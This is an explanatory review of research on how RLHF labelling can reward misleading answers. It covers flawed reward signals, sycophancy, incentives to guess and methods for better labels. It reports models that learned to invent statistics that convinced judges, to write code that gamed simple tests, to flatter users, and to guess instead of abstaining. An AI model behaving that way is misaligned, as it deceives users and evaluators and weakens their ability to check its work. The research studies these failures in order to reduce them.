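Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could teach a model to convince people of wrong answers without being asked to. They used two tasks that already had gold labels.

In the reading task, the model received a question from QuALITY with two possible answers and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the automatic tests, 34 on average.

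The researchers then followed these steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate people's answers and arguments for the reading task, and a coding model of similar size to imitate correct programs.
2. They trained these models further by reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two different reward models. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests.
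3. They drew 250 questions for each task and had people judge the outputs from before and after this training, without saying which model had produced them.

The researchers hired 35 judges through Upwork for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. For the programming task, they used 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. The judges earned more when they were right. The researchers had already dropped candidates who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

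Approval went up in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on untimed judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
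| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it got wrong. There were about 100 such questions per comparison, so each increase has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With the reward model trained on untimed judgements, judges' verdicts on the reading questions became less accurate than random guessing.

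The judges did not seem to try less hard with the trained model. In the reading task, they used their full three minutes for both models. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

After training, the reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, which the judge cited as a reason to agree. Programs written after training were harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that people tend to write. One passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests but all of the judge's own, while the program from before training had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

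Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, and had people repeat the evaluation on 160 of the original questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that reinforcement learning does not have to make mistakes more convincing, and that the flawed rewards were at least part of the cause. But in the reading task, this correctness reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the model was not rewarded for writing a better argument. Its arguments were often unconvincing, and judges tended to mark themselves as unsure.

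Other work has had more success with training aimed directly at accuracy. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) reports that a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way made 58% fewer factual errors in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions than Llama-2-chat, an assistant of the same size.

### The time limit in Wen and colleagues' study

It is tempting to read this experiment as proof that rushed labelling teaches models to mislead people. But the limits of three and ten minutes applied to the judges who tested the models, and their verdicts were not used for training. The data behind each reward came from somewhere else:

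- One reading reward model learned from people who had been told to do their best without a time limit.
- The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two AI models. These users can take as long as they like, though Wen and colleagues think that they often spend very little time.
- The programming reward came from automatic tests, chosen to resemble the checks people made in a pilot study.

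The reward model trained on untimed judgements raised the false positive rate by 24.1 percentage points, and the one trained on Arena votes raised it by 23.5. If slow labelling reliably prevented the problem, the increase from the untimed judgements should have been smaller. But the two sets of labels also differed in size, subject and format, so this comparison can't show that time makes no difference.

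The three-minute limit may also have made the measured effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Judges could read about a fifth of a passage, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With 20 minutes, they might have caught many of the invented quotations. Wen and colleagues did not test longer or shorter limits.

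The tasks were narrow as well. The judges had the whole passage in front of them or could run the program, whereas a labeller checking a claim about a drug needs to find a reliable source. The models, with about seven billion parameters each, are also small and old by 2026 standards. Newer models might write more persuasive arguments, but they would also get many of these questions right.

### Bugs in the experiment

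A more serious problem is that the results may depend on faulty code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of the findings. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims.

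The correction by Chandna and colleagues makes the increases in false positives much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. The judges may well have been fooled as often as Wen and colleagues reported, but by models that a properly working training procedure would not have produced. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They also did not repeat all three experiments, so they have not shown that the effect would disappear in every case.

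No one seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment on a model from 2026. The most useful repeat would fix the bugs, use questions that require looking things up, and include reward models trained on both quick and careful labels.

### How a reward model weighs truth against other qualities

A reward model can favour false answers even if labellers value truth, because truth is only one of the qualities that affect their choices. The analysis of Anthropic's preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, mentioned earlier, used a formula much like the one for reward scores. The probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is

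$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if A has more of quality $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The number $\alpha_i$ measures how much labellers value that quality. This formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had set aside for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

For the strongest single quality, $\alpha$ was about 0.24, which raises the probability of winning from 50% to 56%. Suppose truthfulness is this strong, and that A is more truthful while B is better in two other ways that each matter as much as truthfulness. The sum is then −0.24, and A wins only 44% of the time. Labellers in this example care about truth, but the reward model still learns to score the less truthful answer higher.

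Sharma and colleagues also tested Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2, which was trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. When a user stated a misconception, the model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, though less reliably for the hardest misconceptions. Both corrections were true, so much of the difference between the two results came from the explanation.

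For those hardest misconceptions, the researchers generated 4,096 answers from a model told to agree with the user, and had the reward model pick the best one. About 75% of the chosen answers still endorsed the misconception. A reward model that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%, so the actual reward model often rejected truthful answers that were available. The remaining 25% were presumably cases where none of the 4,096 answers was truthful.

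Part of this could be fixed without collecting new labels. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation given to the reward model, it selected fewer sycophantic answers. It must already have learned something about the difference between truth and agreement, even if it did not give truth enough weight by default.

But optimising for this reward model did not always increase sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 ordinary answers reduced two of the three kinds measured: changing an answer to match the user's opinion, and repeating the user's mistakes. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present at the start. Preference labels were probably one of several causes. Claude 2 is long out of date, but reward models still have to combine accuracy with other qualities in a single score.

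### Votes and ratings from users

Companies can also collect preferences from the people who use their assistants. These preferences are cheap and plentiful, but users usually have no instructions to check facts, and they may be judging an answer to a question about their own beliefs.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. They had an AI grader examine conversations from three public datasets. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

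| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had asked the question | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, people only slightly preferred responses that agreed with the user, and this preference was often appropriate because the user was right. But if most users' claims in the training data are correct, labellers will usually prefer the response that agrees, and a reward model trained on their choices may reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

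Arena voters strongly preferred agreement in one case where it was inappropriate, when the user made an invalid moral claim. An example is the claim that it is fine to read a partner's messages secretly because couples shouldn't have secrets. The preferred answers agreed with such claims more than the rejected answers did, by 23.4 points. Arena voters ask their own questions, so they may be judging an answer that contradicts them. Community Alignment's annotators, who took part in a study of people's values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

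These results don't show that speed caused the difference, because the voters, questions and models all differed between datasets, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not compare quick votes with slow ones. Moral claims also differ from factual ones. On contested factual claims, the margin on Arena was 7.8 points, smaller than for valid factual claims. The researchers' AI grader matched the majority verdict of human labellers on about 92% of 299 test cases, so some classification errors are likely.

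In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it suspected that several changes besides the new reward had contributed.

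A user can press the thumbs-up button in a second without checking anything. Someone who has just read that their business plan is brilliant has an obvious reason to press it, even if the plan's sales figures make no sense. The rollback is good evidence that giving such ratings too much influence can be harmful. It is weaker evidence about invented facts, because the problem was mainly flattery and several things changed at once.

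Replacing users with AI judges does not necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge. When the grading criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model inappropriately agreed with users about three percentage points more often than when the criteria played them down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, so the three-point difference is not an estimate for typical criteria.

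### Why guessing can pay

Even when every factual judgement is correct, a developer can encourage fabrication by giving a model no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should always guess, because guessing might earn a point and can't lose one.

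In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing still scores higher on average than declining to answer when declining earns zero.

Kalai and colleagues trace the false answers to pretraining. They show mathematically that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance in these cases, but the usual tests give developers a reason not to train it that way.

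In an illustrative test of 1,000 questions, two assistants each know the answers to 600. The cautious one abstains on the other 400, while the guessing one answers them all and gets 10% right. Under the usual scoring, the cautious assistant gets 600 points and the guessing one gets 640, so a company that picked the higher score would release the guessing one, even though it gave 360 false answers.

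A penalty of a quarter of a point for each wrong answer reverses the result, lowering the guessing assistant's score to 550. The break-even penalty is 40/360, or about 0.11 points. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the scoring of the main benchmarks along similar lines, because they think a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence beside dozens of tests that reward guessing.

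Labellers can create a stronger incentive to guess than an exam does, because they don't have an answer key. Suppose that a guess is right with probability $q$, and that labellers spot a wrong one with probability $d$. The share of guesses that look right is

$$q + (1-q)(1-d).$$

Suppose $q = 0.1$ and $d = 0.3$, where the value of $d$ is about the rate estimated earlier for ordinary answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Of the 400 guesses, 292 (73%) look right to labellers, including 40 that are right and 252 that are wrong. Labellers catch the other 108. If they awarded points as in the exam, they would have to deduct more than 292/108, or about 2.7 points, per caught error for guessing to lose points on average. This is about 24 times the penalty needed with a perfect answer key. Giving labellers more time would help if it raised $d$. At $d = 0.8$, the necessary penalty falls to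 about 0.39 points.

### Objections to the guessing argument

Some versions of the argument are too sweeping. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely used benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and claims that reward models also penalise abstention. Some do, depending on the labels they are trained on. InstructGPT's labellers seem to have rewarded doubt so much that the model hedged on a simple question about a pumpkin. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite evidence that RLHF and similar methods have reduced some errors, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

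A benchmark score also affects a model only through how its developers use it. They may use it as a training reward, use it to choose between versions, or just report it in an announcement. Kalai and colleagues make a good case that the incentive exists, but they do not measure how much of any assistant's hallucination it causes. A developer that cares about false answers can already count them separately and reject a model that guesses too often.

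Some experimental evidence supports changing the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers and an added reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off, as the exam example would predict, because a model that is rewarded too much for abstaining can do well by refusing questions it could answer.

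Those models were trained with an answer key. With human labels, a company would have to reward abstentions based on judgements that may be wrong. A labeller who believes an invented citation will mark the abstention beside it as a failure to answer, even when instructed to reward humility.

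## Tests of other ways to collect labels

A company that can't afford an hour of labelling per answer can still change how labellers use their time. Researchers have had labellers mark individual errors, check an AI model's suggestions, or review only the doubtful cases. Most of these methods got more useful labels from the same human effort. But researchers usually tested the labels themselves, or how much people liked the resulting answers, and seldom counted the trained model's false claims.

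### Marking errors sentence by sentence

A preference label doesn't show which claim decided the labeller's choice. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, collected more specific feedback on answers from T5-large, a small Google model:

1. The model answered a question using passages that contained the necessary information.
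2. A labeller marked any irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. In the rest, they marked facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support.
3. The labeller noted missing information and wrote a corrected answer.
4. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of the three kinds of problem.
5. During reinforcement learning, the factuality reward model scored every sentence, so the model got feedback on each one instead of a single score at the end.

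Marking errors took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as comparing four answers to the same question. Writing an answer from scratch took about 15 minutes. Labellers agreed with each other more when marking errors than when comparing answers.

The table shows the share of sentences that the factuality reward model judged free of errors after each kind of training.

| Training | Sentences judged free of factual errors |
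|---|---|
| 1,000 human-written answers | 74.9% |
| All the human-written answers, about 3,850 | 75.6% |
| 1,000 human-written answers, then RLHF with preference labels | 78.1% |
| 1,000 human-written answers, then RLHF with marked errors | 81.6% |

These scores are biased towards the last method, because the same reward model helped train it. However, people who checked answers to 200 test questions also found the fewest factual errors with that method. Training on preference labels also greatly reduced factual errors compared with the starting model, though by less. When people compared the overall quality of the two RLHF models' answers, they preferred the model trained on marked errors 30.5% of the time and the model trained on preference labels 24.5% of the time, with the rest tied.

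Scoring every sentence can also encourage padding. The reward model added 0.5 points for each sentence it classified as factual and subtracted 0.5 for each it classified as wrong, so one extra sentence copied from a passage could cancel out the penalty for a false one. The reward for relevance limited this padding. When Wu and colleagues cut its weight from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became nearly 50% longer, and the share of sentences classified as factual rose from 76% to 86%, probably in part because the answers copied more of the passages.

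This matters because more than 80% of the errors that labellers marked were in the direct answer to the question. In the Japanese fact-checking study, most false claims were supporting details or irrelevant remarks. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues' model could copy its details from the passages. An ordinary assistant without such passages could also invent details, and labellers would have to search for the evidence themselves.

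### Turning criticism into training pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues used marked passages to produce new preference pairs. Their method was as follows:

1. A labeller read a question and two answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons for each.
2. The labeller also chose the better answer.
3. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had written the answers, rewrote them, fixing one disliked passage at a time.
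4. Each version and the next one became a training pair, with the later version as the preferred answer.

The full procedure took an average of 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for a plain comparison. Labellers disliked 4.7 passages per answer, so each item could produce about ten training pairs instead of one. But the extra 36 seconds is far too short for a three-minute fact-check, and labellers were told only to "briefly skim" the source document. They could mark passages as factually wrong but had little time to find such errors.

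Four people then compared answers from the trained models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The model trained on step-by-step rewrites scored 1634, and the one trained on ordinary preference pairs scored 1465. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means people would prefer the first model's answer about 73% of the time. There were only 263 comparisons across all the models, so the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 81%.

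The number of pairs made little difference. When CH-Wang and colleagues cut the 1,303 rewritten pairs to 277, to match the other methods, the rating fell only to 1620. Pairs that differ in one specific improvement seem to teach the model more about what people like than pairs that differ in many ways. The researchers did not measure factual accuracy.

If a labeller misses an invented study cited in an answer and marks only a clumsy sentence elsewhere, this method leaves the citation in both the old and the new version, so the pair doesn't teach the model to prefer it. In an ordinary comparison, the same citation could lead the labeller to prefer the answer that contains it. However, CH-Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the fully rewritten answers, which would train it to imitate any fabrication left in them.

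The rewriting can also add mistakes. If a labeller marks a date as wrong, the model has to find the right one in the document and might insert another wrong date instead. The researchers used software to check that each rewrite changed the text in the required way, but they don't describe any check that the new text was true.

### Using an AI critic

An AI critic can point out possible errors before a labeller decides on a rating. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained for this purpose, mainly reviewed computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it as follows:

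1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug.
2. They rated several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should find.
3. A reward model learned to predict their ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Human reviewers caught fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic did, although they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult manuals. The researchers thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes lacked specialist knowledge. A long time limit therefore doesn't guarantee that people find most errors, at least in difficult code.

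In another test, reviewers started with the critic's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone, but contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. The critic by itself produced even more of these. Longer critiques generally contained more real problems and more false ones.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critic had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

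The 24% covers only the answers the critic had flagged, so the comparison does not show that the critic found four times as many errors overall. If the critic flagged a share $f$ of all the "flawless" answers, reviewers would find serious problems in $0.24f$ of the total. If $f$ were one quarter, this would be 6%, the same as a second look without the critic. But reviewers would read only a quarter as many answers, so the critic could still save a lot of time.

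Reviewers may also accept a convincing critique that is wrong. These answers had no gold labels, so some of the 24% could be mistakes by the critic that people accepted. The study also did not train an assistant on the improved labels, so it did not test its assumption that catching more bugs would lead to better models. The paper acknowledged that critics could introduce consistent biases that make training worse.

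Unlike the random ratings discussed earlier, such biases can lead the reward model to favour the wrong answer. If a critic wrongly objected to a correct drug dose and persuaded 60% of labellers to choose a different one, the reward model would learn to score the correct dose lower than the wrong one.

### Giving labellers search engines and AI assistants

Skywork's labelling project provides some of the most direct evidence on what labellers need. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 on a group of reward-model benchmarks.

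| What labellers had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and full rules for checking | 3.2 |

Before this relabelling, reward models trained on the three sets had scored within 0.6 points of one another. The difference between the first two conditions could therefore be due to the data, but the gain from the tools and checking rules is probably real. The reason for that gain is less clear, because labellers with tools may also have spent longer on each pair, and Liu and colleagues do not report the time for each condition. A company that gave its labellers the search engine without the rules on how to use it could get a similar gain or none at all.

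The full Skywork project combined human and automatic labelling:

1. People labelled a relatively small set of pairs using these tools.
2. The team tested a reward model on the human labels and looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong.
3. AI models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples.
4. After eight rounds of this, reward models and AI judges filtered tens of millions of existing pairs without further human labelling.

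In an earlier version of the project, training on another 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on data filtered with human guidance scored 79.0, compared with 74.2 when the team filtered with AI alone. The human-guided version reached 83.0 when the team also reversed the labels it believed were wrong and added those pairs.

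The human labelling was fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported 10 to 70 cents each, these would have cost about $8,000 to $80,000.

Skywork's earlier reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.9% on the factual questions in RewardBench 2, and the new one of the same size scored 84.6%. This is encouraging, although AI models decided which answers in that test were accurate. Liu and colleagues also trained assistants with the new reward models. These assistants did better on general chat benchmarks, but the researchers did not test whether they stated fewer falsehoods.

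Liu and colleagues also checked other ways of labelling against their own human-verified labels. On objective questions, people without AI tools matched those labels 81% of the time, and AI models alone matched them 75% of the time. Combining the two raised the match to 87%, and giving the AI models similar human-labelled examples raised it to 93%. But the people who made the verified labels had used AI tools, so the comparison favours methods that use AI.

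### Labelling claims automatically

Using AI instead of human labellers makes checking very cheap. For the MUCH dataset, Dentan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three short extracts from a relevant Wikipedia page and had each model label every claim in an answer as correct or incorrect. Labelling 34,145 claims cost about $50, or about 0.15 cents per claim. People working at 350 claims an hour would have needed nearly 100 hours. The Japanese annotation company charged $2.50 per check, but its checks involved harder claims and up to ten web pages.

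The researchers kept only answers for which the two models agreed on every claim. Two people then labelled a sample of 200. Agreement with the AI labels, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for one person and 0.85 for the other. Agreement between the two people was slightly higher, at 0.92.

These figures describe the easier claims that remained after the filter removed 24% of the answers and 39% of the claims. Before filtering, the kappa was 0.75 between the two AI models and 0.80 between the two people, in a different sample. After filtering, many of the disagreements came from claims that the Wikipedia page didn't cover.

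A filter like this removes long answers more often than short ones. Based on the study's totals, the removed answers had about 8.5 claims each, twice as many as the answers that were kept. If two models disagree on 5% of claims at random, they agree on every claim in 81% of answers with four claims, but in only 57% of answers with 11. A company that trained on the remaining data would have fewer examples of the long, detailed answers in which errors are hardest to find.

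Dentan and colleagues did not train an assistant on their labels. Their guidelines counted a refusal to answer as correct because it introduces no false claim. If a developer used these labels as a reward, an assistant could therefore get a perfect score by refusing every question, unless the developer also rewarded useful information.

Training on automatic factuality scores improved the model in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, but the *FLAME* results suggest that more accurate examples alone aren't enough.

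### Sending doubtful labels to people

People can also review only the labels that seem most likely to be wrong. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had one AI model label each item and another estimate the chance that the label was wrong. People then checked the items with the highest estimates, up to a fixed budget. This cut the cost of human labelling by up to 90%. On most of the datasets, models trained on the resulting labels performed within 2% of models trained entirely on human labels.

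The tasks were to classify images and short texts and to answer questions about medical images. They were simpler than checking an assistant's answer, which can contain a dozen claims and require several sources to check. The study measured the trained models' accuracy on these tasks, so it can't show whether the method would reduce made-up facts.

Suppose that an AI model wrongly labels 80 out of 1,000 factual answers, and that people have time to review 100. If they choose at random, they will correct about eight errors. If a second model flags 100 answers for them, including 60 of the 80 with wrong labels, they can correct all 60. They would not see the other 20 errors, which neither model recognised. Reviewing another 100 answers at random from the unflagged 900 should reveal about two of those 20, which would warn the company that unflagged errors exist.

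Ideally, the second model makes different mistakes from the first. In this study, using a different model to look for errors usually gave the best results, although models were often nearly as good at checking their own labels.

### Writing the criteria once

A company can save specialists' time by having them write scoring criteria for a question and using an AI grader to apply those criteria to every answer. In the earlier study of legal work, lawyers took longer to apply criteria than to compare answers, but an AI grader would take over that step. If a lawyer needed an hour to write the criteria and three minutes to compare two answers, writing criteria would save time after 20 comparisons. The hour is a guess, and complicated questions could take much longer.

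Criteria are good for checking facts that an answer must include. For example, a pharmacist could write down a drug's maximum daily dose, and the grader would only have to look for that number. Criteria are less useful for catching invented details, because the pharmacist can't list every false study that an assistant might cite. The pharmacist could add a rule against made-up references, but the grader would still have to check whether each reference was real.

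Some evidence suggests that explicit criteria help AI graders judge facts. In results collected by Liu and colleagues, LMUnit, a grader that breaks the requirements for an answer into separate tests, scored 87.2% on RewardBench 2's factual questions. Their main reward model scored 84.6% without such tests. But this version of LMUnit used a model about nine times as large, which could explain the difference.

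Style can also affect AI graders' judgments. RM-Bench, another benchmark, uses pairs of answers that may differ by only a few words, for example where a small change introduces a factual error. One reward model with 70 billion parameters chose the right answer 80% of the time when the two answers had a similar style, but only 54% of the time when the wrong answer had the better style, which is hardly better than guessing. The accuracy of Liu and colleagues' main reward model fell less, from 95% to 86.5%. A grader that applies a specialist's criteria could pass an impressive but wrong answer if it has the same weakness.

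### What each method saves

The table compares the methods by their main saving and their likely new errors. A dash means that no comparable cost is available.

| Method | Human time or cost | What it saves | New kind of error | Test of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, Wu and colleagues | 6 minutes, $1.65 per question | Search time, because labellers have the passages | Extra true sentences can offset false ones | Factual errors, counted by people |
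| Marking passages for rewriting, CH-Wang and colleagues | 7.6 minutes per pair of answers | Reading time per training pair | The rewriting model can add mistakes | People's preferences only |
| AI critic, McAleese and colleagues | About 50 minutes for a critique written without help | Some of the need for expertise | Labellers may accept false accusations | None |
| Search and AI tools, Liu and colleagues | 10 seconds to 5 minutes, $0.10–0.70 per pair | Search time and some expertise | Labellers may accept an AI tool's mistakes | General chat benchmarks |
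| Automatic claim labels, Dentan and colleagues | Well under one cent per claim, with no labeller | Nearly all human time | Two models can make the same mistake | None |
| Review of doubtful labels, *ACT as Human* | Up to 90% less than full human labelling | Reading time | Errors that look right to both models go unreviewed | Accuracy on simpler tasks |
| Specialist criteria with an AI grader | – | Repeated use of specialists | Criteria can't anticipate every invention | – |

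Reducing search time is especially promising for fabricated citations, because labellers often can't recognise them by reading. In the earlier ten-minute example, a labeller could check three of 22 claims, which gave a 14% chance of checking the false one. If a tool found the deciding passage and cut each check from three minutes to one, the labeller could check nine claims. The chance would rise to 41%, enough for the reward model to score the cautious answer higher without a longer time limit. But if the tool led the labeller to accept the fabrication one time in five, the detection rate would be only 33%, and the reward model would again score the fabricated answer higher.
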